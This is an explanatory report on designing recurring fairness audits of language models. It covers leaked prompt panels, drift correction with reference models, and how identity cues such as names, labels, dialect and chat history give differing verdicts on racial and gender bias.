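An auditor can check for leaks by drawing more prompts than the first audit needs and holding some back. MLCommons, an industry association, does this for AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. It randomly divided prompts from one pool into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Developers can get the practice set on request, while the official set stays confidential. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to look for signs that models have adapted to the old ones.

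An auditor can test for a leak by comparing the gap on kept prompts with the gap on new ones in the same quarter. If both sets were drawn at random from the same pool, an unaffected model should show the same gap on each, apart from chance. A much smaller gap on the kept prompts suggests a leak. Because the auditor sends both sets to the same model on the same day, an update can't explain the difference unless it affected the kept prompts in particular.

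With a small panel, this comparison can detect only large leaks. If s = 5 and there are 50 kept and 50 new pairs, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 1 point, so a leak that hid half of a 1.5-point gap would probably go unnoticed. With 200 of each, the standard error is still 0.5 points.

Rewriting the kept prompts gives a more precise comparison because each new prompt is paired with an old one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a test on 89 programming tasks, with slight changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. A bias auditor faces a similar problem if rewriting an application changes how strongly the model reacts to the name on it.

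Neither comparison can detect that a developer has trained the model on thousands of applications similar to the auditor's, because new prompts from the same pool would show the same small gap as the old ones. The improvement is genuine if the training also made the model fairer to real applicants, but auditors can check that only with a sample of real applications.

When a panel of prompts has leaked, the auditor may have to replace all of it. Sending the old and new panels together for one quarter shows how much of the next change in results comes from the switch. *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* describes a similar overlap during the redesign of the Dutch labour-force survey. For the first six months of 2010, statisticians ran the first round of interviews under both designs, each with a full-sized sample. They didn't do the same for the later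 rounds, mainly because of budget limits.

### A test built on live news

New prompts from a regularly updated source reduce the risk of a leak. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from the latest BBC and Reuters stories. It combines each headline and short description with 42 identity labels, such as "Muslim", "Rural American" and "Veteran", and seven families of prompts. One family has the form "I am Y. Tell me how this news article X impacts me." Each story produces 42 × 7 = 294 prompts per model. The main study covered 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 12 monitoring runs.

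The test has no score for how well each group does. Instead, it measures how much the answers differ across related identities, such as the seven religious labels. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers based on the words in it and calculated the average distance D between answers for different identities. To allow for chance, they also calculated the average distance N between repeated answers for one identity and subtracted it:

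S = max(0, D − N)

On average, D was 0.050 and N was 0.014, a difference of 0.036. Replacing the identities with neutral labels such as "Group A" gave a distance of 0.023, so real identities changed the answers more than arbitrary labels did. Rewording the prompts hardly changed the result (0.048). Questions about actions and policies produced the largest differences (0.072).

Setting negative values to zero creates a problem for repeated audits. Suppose identity has no effect and chance makes D − N equal to +0.01 for one set of answers and −0.01 for another. The scores are 0.01 and 0, so the average is 0.005 when it should be zero. A model whose answers became more random could therefore get a higher score even if identity still had no effect on them.

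Haque and colleagues present the scores as a way to find answers for people to review, and they did not have anyone rate the answers for harm. A high score may be appropriate, since a story about immigration policy affects some readers more than others. The setup also encourages tailored answers. The prompts begin with "I am Y", and the system prompt tells the model that it is an expert on how news affects demographic groups and should avoid generic statements. Because the distance depends on word choice, two answers with the same meaning can count as different. When the researchers switched to a method that captures meaning better, the new distances correlated with the old ones at 0.82.

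The 12 runs also provide little evidence about change over time. They come from four batches of news and three providers, and the paper lists the same access date, March 9, 2026, for all the models.

### Separating changes in the model from changes in the news

Using fresh news keeps the panel from going stale, but it brings back the problem of the test changing between audits. Haque and colleagues found an average distance of 0.039 for stories unrelated to identity, such as sport and weather, and 0.058 for stories on topics such as immigration and voting. If half the stories in March and 80% in June were of the second kind, the average would rise by 0.0057, from 0.0485 to 0.0542, even if no model had changed. That rise is larger than the difference between the averages for Anthropic's and Google's models (0.052 and 0.056).

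Fixed weights, like those for the employer's two tasks, would remove this effect, but not the differences between individual immigration stories. Reusing some of March's stories in June would help more, although a new model may have trained on them by then.

An auditor can also run an unchanged model alongside the served one. An open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, works best because the auditor can keep a copy that no provider will update. Suppose the served model's gap rises from 1.5 to 2.4 on fresh prompts, while the unchanged model's gap rises from 1.0 to 1.6. Apart from chance, the new prompts account for the unchanged model's rise of 0.6. If they affected both models equally, they also account for 0.6 of the served model's rise of 0.9, leaving 0.3 to attribute to a change in the served model.

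*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how well this kind of correction can work. The study used 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Although the models in the sample had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. To correct each model's trend, the researchers estimated the monthly shift using only votes on other models, then subtracted it. This cut the average model's trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The shift came mainly from stricter voters, whereas in a news-based audit it would come from the stories.

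The correction works only if the shift affects both models similarly, and news may affect them differently. Between the first and second batches in the study by Haque and colleagues, the average distance rose from 0.045 to 0.065 for Anthropic's models and fell from 0.070 to 0.060 for Google's. The paper gives one access date for all of them, so the news and chance are more likely explanations than updates. An auditor who used a Google model as the unchanged reference would have concluded that Anthropic's models had shifted by 0.030, more than the 0.020 measured without the correction. Using several unchanged models would at least show how much their reactions differ.

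The second model also adds its own chance error. If both models' gaps have standard deviation s, and c is the correlation between their gaps on the same prompt, the corrected change has variance (4s²/n)(1 − c) with fresh samples. The uncorrected variance is 2s²/n, so the correction reduces chance error only when c is above 0.5. With s = 5 and n = 100, the corrected change has a standard error of 0.45 at c = 0.8 and 0.89 at c = 0.2. The standard error for the served model alone is 0.71.

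The auditor should run the unchanged model on the same hardware and software each time, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can alter how it runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and found signs of nine changes across the 14 services it tracked at one provider, Fireworks. AILuminate's reference wouldn't work for this purpose, because MLCommons bases it on the two best-scoring small open-weight models available and expects it to improve over time. A chatbot that stays the same could therefore get a lower grade.

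## How auditors simulate a person's identity

After choosing the applications, the auditor has to signal each applicant's demographic group without changing anything that should affect the score. Suppose an applicant for the sales post has sold office equipment for four years. The table shows how the auditor could use each of the common identity cues to present him as a White or a Black man.

| Cue | White version | Black version |
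|---|---|---|
| Name | "Greg Walsh" at the top of the application | "Jamal Washington" at the top |
| Stated label | A line reading "The applicant is a White man" | A line reading "The applicant is a Black man" |
| Dialect | "I have been selling office equipment for four years" | "I been selling office equipment for four years" |
| Earlier conversation | A White man's chat about desks for a small flat, placed before the application | A Black man's chat that began with the same question |
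| Chatbot memory | A stored note: "User's name is Greg" | A stored note: "User's name is Jamal" |

The employer's software sends only applications, so the earlier conversation and the stored note suit a different audit, in which the applicant asks a chatbot to score a draft application before submitting it.

### Choosing names

Most auditors use names to simulate a person's identity, starting from data that link names to groups. Some datasets give the share of people with a given first name who are Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. Others record which race survey respondents associate with a name.

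The auditor then sets a rule for which names qualify. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) kept first names that occurred more than 1,000 times and belonged mostly to one racial group, then took the 50 most concentrated names for each combination of race and gender. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) required at least 90% of the people with a name to belong to one group for Asian, Black and Hispanic names, but only 70% for White names, because people of other backgrounds sometimes take English names.

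With surnames, the auditor has to choose between distinctive names and common ones. A rule such as "at least 90% Black" finds distinctive surnames that few people have. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, instead ranked surnames by how likely a member of the group is to have them:

P(name | race) = P(race | name) × P(name) / P(race)

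In the 2010 U.S. census, Williams was the most common surname among Black people and Smith the third most common, but most people with either name were not Black. Of the 1.63 million people named Williams, 47.7% were Black (about 775,000), compared with 23.1% of the 2.44 million named Smith (about 565,000). To get clearer signals, Wei and colleagues asked each model whether statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" were true, and kept the 34 combinations of title and surname per race that the model classified most clearly. Titles also affected the classification. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, identified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean".

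Gaebler and colleagues chose first names and surnames together. They took 100,000 names from North Carolina's public voter file and used an OpenAI model to turn each into a list of numbers. For each of their eight groups, they trained a statistical model to predict membership from those numbers, then kept the 20 names with the highest predicted probability.

The auditors also had to make the rest of each teaching application fit the new name. They changed pronouns and titles, and replaced mentions of a husband, a wife or the applicant's ethnic background with placeholders. They also replaced every applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random.

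### Labels, dialect and earlier conversations

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) created several kinds of demographic cue for the same questions. The questions asked for advice on health, pay or the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

The simplest cue was a stated label, such as "User is a Black male". The auditors combined words for race, gender and nationality into 23 versions, so that no result depended on a choice of wording, such as "Black" over "African American". A label makes the group clear, but real users rarely introduce themselves this way. Labels can also trigger a model's safeguards. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, report that GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race.

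For the dialect cue, Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano translate the prompts literally into African American Vernacular English. For example, "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". The 14,440 translated prompts combined 546 reusable parts. A native speaker checked every part and corrected two. An automatic comparison showed that the translations kept all the numbers and were about as long as the originals.

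The dialect used in the translated prompts has no direct White counterpart. The researchers compared these prompts with standard American English, which people of every race write. A regional dialect common among White speakers would also have signalled region or class. In the hiring example, dialect suits the written interview answers better than the applications, since few applicants write a résumé in dialect.

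The earlier conversations came from two public collections, the Community Alignment Dataset and PRISM, which record who took part in each chat. The researchers grouped the chats into sets of four, one each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, and added the same question after each chat. In the Community Alignment sets, all four people had started from the same opening message. The PRISM sets were matched on features such as the number of turns but not on topic. One chat might be about cats and another about reparations for slavery, so a difference in the model's answers could be a reaction to the topic rather than to the person's identity.

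### Names in a chatbot's memory

A chatbot may know a user's name before the conversation starts. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, reports that ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. It defines *first-person fairness* as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone the user asks it to judge.

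The model could receive the name through ChatGPT's Memory feature or through Custom Instructions. Memory saves notes from earlier chats, most often "User's name is" followed by the name. Custom Instructions hold a profile that the user writes, and the researchers used lines such as "My name is Ashley." The model also receives a hidden message that this profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when a request directly relates to it.

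The researchers took 1.1 million prompts from real ChatGPT users and generated new answers under different stored names. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which name had received which answer. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, or the reverse, would be a harmful stereotype.

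The final score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed ones. Suppose a model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the name. The woman gets teaching and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse happens in another quarter, so the score is zero.

For gender, the score was below 0.1% on random chats for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on those requests. The study found no significant differences in the quality of answers by gender or race. Its results on race are less certain, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less with people's on race than on gender. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for Black–White comparisons and 0.34 for Hispanic–White ones.

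Across 66 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's stereotype score was also about twice as high when ChatGPT stored the name in Memory as when it stored it in Custom Instructions, though much the same tasks scored highest with both. OpenAI published the hidden message for Custom Instructions, so outsiders can imitate that feature through the API, but they can't fully imitate Memory. An outside audit of GPT-4o-mini would therefore have found only about half the effect of a name stored in Memory.

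### What else a name carries

Names also suggest class. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) took its first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan. Of the 18 names for one race, 11 were in the highest quarter by mothers' education, compared with none of the 14 names for the other. Choosing only the names that most strongly signal race can make this worse, because it tends to exclude names common among highly educated mothers. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), people perceive those names as less strongly racial than other names from the same group.

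A name may also suggest religion and age. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used include Mohammad and Fatima among the Black names and Shlomo and Yitzchok among the White ones. One list has Bessie, Hattie and Minnie for Black women and Bronwyn and Elyssa, which sound like the names of much younger people, for White women. If a model scores the White women higher on a sales application, the difference may be due to the ages their names suggest.

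Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate some of these associations. They gave small open-weight models 30 sentences with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted best. In half of the rounds, the names had the same gender, but one was popular in the 1980s and the other in the 2010s. In the other half, the names came from the same decade but differed in gender. The models gave 300,000 answers in total. (The abstract counts six models, but the tables list five.)

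The researchers then estimated how each attribute changed the odds that a model would choose a name. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Each ratio is for a one-unit difference on the paper's scale for that attribute.

| Attribute of the name | Effect on the odds, lowest to highest model | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.45 to 0.78 | All five models chose male names less often |
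| Older | 0.93 to 1.90 | Four of five preferred older names |
| More popular | 1.03 to 1.79 | All five preferred popular names |
| More strongly White | 0.94 to 1.21 | Three of five preferred White names |

The order of the two names mattered more than any of these attributes, with the models 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. The result for age is hard to interpret because some sentences described someone who had just turned 45 or was going to a 20-year school reunion, and an older name is a sensible choice for such a person. The effect of race was small and inconsistent, and Bhetwal and colleagues balanced the pairs by gender and decade but not by race. Popularity shifted the odds in every model, so an auditor who compares common White names with rare Black ones may also be measuring popularity.

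### Testing names before the audit

Auditors can check names by asking people what the names suggest. In an early version of this check, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) looked up photographs of people with the chosen first names. The photographs matched the expected race in 88% of cases for the Black names and 96% for the White names.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed 30 full names to ten volunteers and, separately, to four language models. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender 97.3% of the time. But they also read names as lower status in 56% of ratings for the Black names and in none for the White names. They read the Hispanic names as foreign-born in 95% of ratings, so the researchers do not interpret any result for those names as an effect of race.

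The models were a poor substitute for people in judging the status of names. One model classified 93% of the Black names as lower status, while another classified none that way. A model that associates a name with high status may still score a person with that name no differently. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) treats such a link as evidence of an association only.

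The volunteers also rated how easy the names were to pronounce. White men's names scored second lowest of the six groups, and "Geoffrey Schroeder" was the hardest name. White men's names had also received the lowest scores in the hiring test, so difficult pronunciation could have explained that result. Morla and colleagues removed everyone named Schroeder and recalculated the four comparisons that had shown a clear effect. Three of the four kept the same direction, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

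A name that is clear on its own may be much less clear inside a prompt. When Tonneau and colleagues put only a first name into a stored note and allowed the model to answer "Unknown", GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues, who changed full names, pronouns and titles throughout a long application, found over 90% agreement for most of their models. An auditor should therefore run this check on the finished applications.

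Testing can show that a name signals class, but it can't remove the signal. Auditors can partly correct for this by varying class separately. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of how models review academic papers, combined every author name with universities of different prestige. In the hiring example, the auditor could give both Greg and Jamal a prestigious college in one version and a little-known one in another. If the gap between them shrinks when both have the prestigious college, the model was probably using the name to guess class.

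### Two studies that set the pattern

Many later studies follow the designs of two audits first published in 2024, one by Salinas and colleagues and the other by Gaebler and colleagues. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle or what starting salary to propose. They took 40 first names from a survey of racial perceptions and added the surname Washington to names perceived as Black and Becker to names perceived as White, leaving out "Denzel Washington" because of the actor. They ran 42 prompts 100 times for each name and collected 168,000 responses.

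GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for bicycles and cars when the seller had a Black name. Across the scenarios other than sport, Black women's names got the worst results. Predictions about basketball players favoured Black names, which also fits a stereotype.

Adding a number to the prompt, such as the car's market value, made the offers almost identical, but adding a description without a number sometimes increased the gap. For a house, some responses included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood, so at least part of that gap came from what the name suggested about wealth.

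In the teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the opposite direction. They suspected that the district's racially diverse schools might have influenced the models, so they reran the test on GPT-3.5 with a mostly White district in West Virginia, but the pattern remained.

The two studies differ in the task, the names and the amount of information in the prompt, so nobody can tell from them alone which difference reversed the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, list later studies whose results also differ in the direction of the bias. They tested newer models on applications that differed only in the name. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medicine showed a significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points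 higher, which was not significant after that correction.

Newer models may be fairer, but the full profiles Vohra and Ravikiran gave them may also explain the result, since Salinas and colleagues had found that useful numbers can remove a gap. Either way, the later work makes it hard to defend a general claim that language models penalise Black names. It also shows that a name can't stand in for every other cue, because a different cue for the same group can reverse the result.

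### Combined groups and short lists

An audit that averages over race can miss a problem for Black women. Suppose White women score 2 points higher than White men, and Black women score 2 points lower than Black men. With equal numbers in each group, the average gender gap is zero. Auditors therefore test each combination of race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations, and kept the surname the same for men and women of the same race so that only the first name signalled gender. Eloundou and colleagues used the same names and found the strongest harmful gender stereotypes among White names and the weakest among Asian ones.

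Studies that use the same list of names are easier to compare, but they also share its flaws. In a short list, one unusual name can also shift the result. If an auditor uses five names per group and one belongs to a celebrity whom the model scores 5 points higher than the others, the group's average rises by a whole point. Replacing that name in June would then look like a change in the model, and a larger one than the 0.9 points in the hiring example. The auditor should keep each name with the same application from one audit to the next, and check whether the gap remains when each name is left out in turn.

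Auditors can make a longer list of names by combining first names with surnames, but many of the full names then share a first name or surname. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) gets about 500 full names per group this way. Those for White men combine just 19 first names with 26 surnames, including Stoltzfus and Yoder, which are distinctively White because they are common among the Amish.

Two lists of names could produce different racial gaps even if they change the answers in similar ways overall. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with few names in common, and the changes that each list caused in the answers correlated at about 0.99. But the changes caused by Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so the high correlation between lists shows mainly that adding any name affects the answers in a similar way.

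### Groups that names signal badly

Some groups have no usable list of names. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* found fewer than 15 Asian names that met its selection rule, so it left the group out. Names don't reliably indicate disability, and most lists sort names into male and female, which leaves out non-binary people. Most names don't strongly suggest a religion either, though some do.

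For these groups, the auditor has to add a statement about the person. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that put short user profiles before factual questions. Models answered less accurately when the profile described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. In a job application, the auditor could add "they/them" to the heading or mention volunteering for a disabled people's association.

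Stating an applicant's identity also adds other information to the application. If one version signals disability through volunteering for a disability group, the volunteering may itself impress a recruiter, so the other version needs equivalent volunteering for a group that doesn't signal disability. Even then, a model may react to the applicant's choice to mention a disability, and many disabled applicants would not mention one.

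Name lists also don't transfer between countries. Nearly all the lists discussed here come from American voter files, census tables and surveys. In the American data that Wei and colleagues used, 42% of people named Lee are Asian, 36% White and 16% Black, and those shares would be different in Britain or South Korea. An auditor in another country needs local records and volunteers, and may need to compare different groups.

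### A swapped name is not a person

Even if the auditor solves all these problems and finds that the model scores Greg and Jamal alike, the result describes only one application with two names on it. Real applicants from different groups also differ in the schools they attended, the jobs they mention and the way they write, and chatbot users differ in what they ask. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing the name can't detect a bias against a group's writing style or choice of topics.

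Models can infer a person's group without seeing a name. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine open-weight models inferred applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés with identifying details removed.

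Defenders of the method reply that it was meant to isolate one causal path, from the name to the score, and not to measure the total difference between groups. If White applicants average 74 on their real applications and Black applicants average 70, the total gap is 4 points. If swapping the names produces a gap of 1.5 points, the auditor knows that the model reacts to names. The rest of the difference could come from relevant experience or from a bias against certain schools or phrases, and the auditor can't tell which from the swap.

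Salinas and colleagues make a similar distinction in legal terms. They see their results as possible evidence of *disparate impact*, where a practice harms one group more than another without a sound justification. Because names only stand in for race, they do not regard the results as direct evidence of *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of their race.

The reply is sound as long as the auditor reports the result as the effect of a name. To learn about the other paths, the auditor can swap schools or rewrite interview answers in separate tests. The auditor can also publish the raw gap between real applicants alongside the gap from the paired test, though the raw gap also depends on who applied that quarter.

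## Why different identity cues give different verdicts

Many auditors report the effect of a name as the model's treatment of Black people or of women. This assumes that other identity cues would have given the same answer. Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They varied 501 questions about health, salaries and the law, and signalled the user's group through a name, a label, a dialect or an earlier conversation. GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, a small open-source model, answered with yes, no or a number.

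### Do different cues move the same answers?

For each question, the researchers took the model's average answer with a cue and subtracted its average answer without one. If a model says yes to a question about tremors 60% of the time without a cue, and 70% of the time when a stored note gives the user a Black name, the name has shifted the answer by 10 points. For question i, cue c and group g, the shift is

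sᵢ(c, g) = yᵢ(c, g) − yᵢ(no cue)

They then correlated these shifts across all questions in a task. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues for the same group raise and lower the same answers in the same proportions.

| Cues compared, same group | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Conversations from two collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
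| Conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The shifts in answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. Labels separated the groups best, but the correlation between groups was still 0.89.

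These correlations reveal little about the size of a group gap. If every answer were exactly 5 points higher for Black names than for White ones, the shifts would correlate perfectly despite the 5-point gap.

In a concurrent study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) appear to find smaller differences between cues, but they measured them differently. They put 1,666 questions to seven models with six cues: names and labels, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and earlier conversations written by either people or a language model. The correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, but they were calculated from the answers themselves, not the shifts. A model recommends a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier under any cue, and such differences between questions push the correlation up. Weeber and colleagues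 also left out dialect, the cue that differed most from the others in the work of Tonneau and colleagues.

### Gaps that change sign

To compare the gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black versions by the average for White versions. A ratio above 1 means more yes answers, or higher salaries, for Black users. They calculated this ratio for each of seven or eight cues, counting each list of names and each collection of conversations as a separate cue.

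| Task | Model | Lowest and highest ratio | Cues that disagreed with the most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 5 of 8 |
| Health | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1 of 8 |
| Health | OLMo 2 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0 of 8 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 3 of 7 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| Legal | OLMo 2 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 5 of 8 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 3 of 8 |
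| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 1 of 8 |
| Salary | OLMo 2 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 4 of 8 |

In eight of the nine task-model combinations, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The exception was OLMo 2 on health questions. The count for gender was also eight of nine.

Some of these reversals are tiny. Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal even though its highest ratio rounds to 1.000. With about a million prompts for each list of names, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The reversal in GPT-5.2's legal advice is larger. An auditor using one cue would have reported that Black users got about 4% fewer yes answers than White users, while an auditor using another would have reported that they got about 2% more.

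The last column of the table adds up to 23 disagreements among 71 verdicts, or 32.4%. For gender, the rate was 22.6%. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with a single cue would misstate the direction of the gap in a quarter to a third of cases. This is too strong, because they allowed three verdicts (favours Black users, favours White users, no difference) and counted "no difference" as a disagreement when most cues showed a gap. The most common verdict is also an unreliable reference. In at least one case, only three of the eight cues supported it, and three of the eight were lists of names that change answers in almost the same way. This may help explain why names rarely disagreed with the reference, while dialect disagreed in six of nine combinations. The rates stayed the same when the researchers used a pooled estimate as the reference.

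Weeber and colleagues also found that whether an auditor finds any difference depends on the cue. They compared groups by age, gender and race on eight tasks, which makes 24 comparisons. Only one comparison showed a significant difference between groups when names were in the system prompt, but 20 did when labels were in the user's message. Conversations written by real people, the most realistic cue, produced significant differences in nine. Only two of those nine comparisons showed exactly the same significant differences with any other cue, and the matching cue was different in each.

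### How strongly a cue signals race

The verdicts differ partly because models often miss the cue. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
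| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation, depending on the collection | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Without an identity cue, Llama and OLMo guessed White for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". If a model treats people differently only when it identifies their race, an audit that uses first names will find a much smaller gap than one that uses labels.

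Earlier conversations give models especially little information about who the user is. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven characteristics of the people behind real conversations. Gender and English proficiency were the only ones it inferred better than a rule of always guessing the most common group. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the user's group from the internal states of two smaller models. These generally beat chance, but only slightly, which suggests that the internal states contained little information about the user's group.

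### What else the cue changes

A cue also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to race. Tonneau and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. Questions without a cue averaged grade 6.1. Dialect lowered this by 0.7, names and labels raised it by 1.1 to 1.6, and earlier conversations raised it by about 5. These conversations also lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288.

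The researchers then estimated how well three things predicted the answer to a given question: the race the cue signalled, the race the model inferred, and the reading level. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, while the signalled race made a difference of only $238. But after the researchers controlled for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, inferred race clearly predicted the answers in only four combinations, none of them with GPT-5.2. For Llama, the original three predictors explained less than 5% of the variation in answers, and the cause of most of the rest is unknown.

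OLMo 2 provides the clearest evidence that an identity cue can change a model's answers without any measured inference of race. It never classified a user writing in African American Vernacular English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. When questions were written in this dialect instead of standard English, it answered yes about 8% more often on health and 4% more often on legal matters, and it recommended salaries about 8% lower, or $6,400 less on a salary of $80,000. Most people who write in this dialect are Black, so the lower salaries would mainly affect Black users even if the model reacts only to grammar and spelling.

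The topic of an earlier conversation can have a similar effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues added 50 questions from each of five fields to the end of thousands of real conversations and had three open-weight models answer them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations for two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Topic was usually the best predictor, with higher recommended salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or job hunting.

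However, conversation topics can differ between groups. In one of the two collections, younger people talked about job hunting more often and also received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can thus treat age groups differently without inferring anyone's age. Matching the conversations by topic removes this effect, although real users experience it. Leaving the topics unmatched preserves the effect but requires many conversations per group. Weeber and colleagues used five per group and did not control their topics, so one or two unusual topics could account for some of the differences they found.

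### When an update changes the signal

An update can change how readily a model infers a group from a name, which is a further problem for recurring audits. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave 35 models the full names and counties of American voters and asked for their race. On 2,000 voters from Florida, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was right 43.5% of the time, and its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, was right 80.3% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both scored below the much older GPT-4o.

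Suppose the employer's model scores applicants 5 points lower when it infers that they are Black, and reacts to nothing else about the name. In March, it infers this for 30% of the applications with Black names and for none of those with White names. The gap in favour of White names is then

5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points

In May, the provider updates the model, and in June it recognises 48% of the Black names:

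5 × 0.48 = 2.4 points

The gap has grown by 0.9 points, although the penalty for applicants the model classifies as Black is still 5 points. An auditor who used a stated race label, which the model identifies correctly every time, would have found a 5-point gap in both months and reported no change.

Both reports would be correct. Real applications carry names, so applicants called Jamal do fare worse in June, and the employer needs to know that. But an auditor would be wrong to explain the change by saying that the model has become more hostile to Black applicants. The change for real applicants may also be smaller than 0.9 points if their files already contained other clues that the old model recognised, such as a historically Black college.

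The opposite case is more dangerous. If the update had cut recognition from 30% to 10% and raised the penalty from 5 points to 9, the gap would have fallen from 1.5 points to 0.9. The audit would show an improvement even though applicants with more obvious cues in their files would lose 4 more points than before.

### A quarterly check of inferred identity

The auditor can look for such changes by asking the served model what it infers. After the scoring run, the auditor draws 200 applications with Black names and 200 with White names from the prompt panel. Each is sent in a separate request that asks for the applicant's most likely race and lists the permitted answers, including "Unknown". Adding the question to the scoring request would draw attention to race and might change the score. The auditor also sends some applications without names to see what the model guesses by default. With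 200 applications drawn separately each quarter, a rise from 30% to 48% would be nearly four times its standard error of about 4.8 points.

The wording and settings have to stay the same, because changing either can greatly alter the result. When Dasanaike shortened the question to little more than the name and place, GPT-4o's accuracy on one sample of voters fell from 75% to 7%, mostly because it gave answers outside the permitted categories. GPT-5.4 mini was right 73% of the time with reasoning switched off. With high reasoning, it labelled 91% of the voters White and its accuracy was 33%. A change to the provider's default amount of reasoning could therefore make recognition appear to fall sharply.

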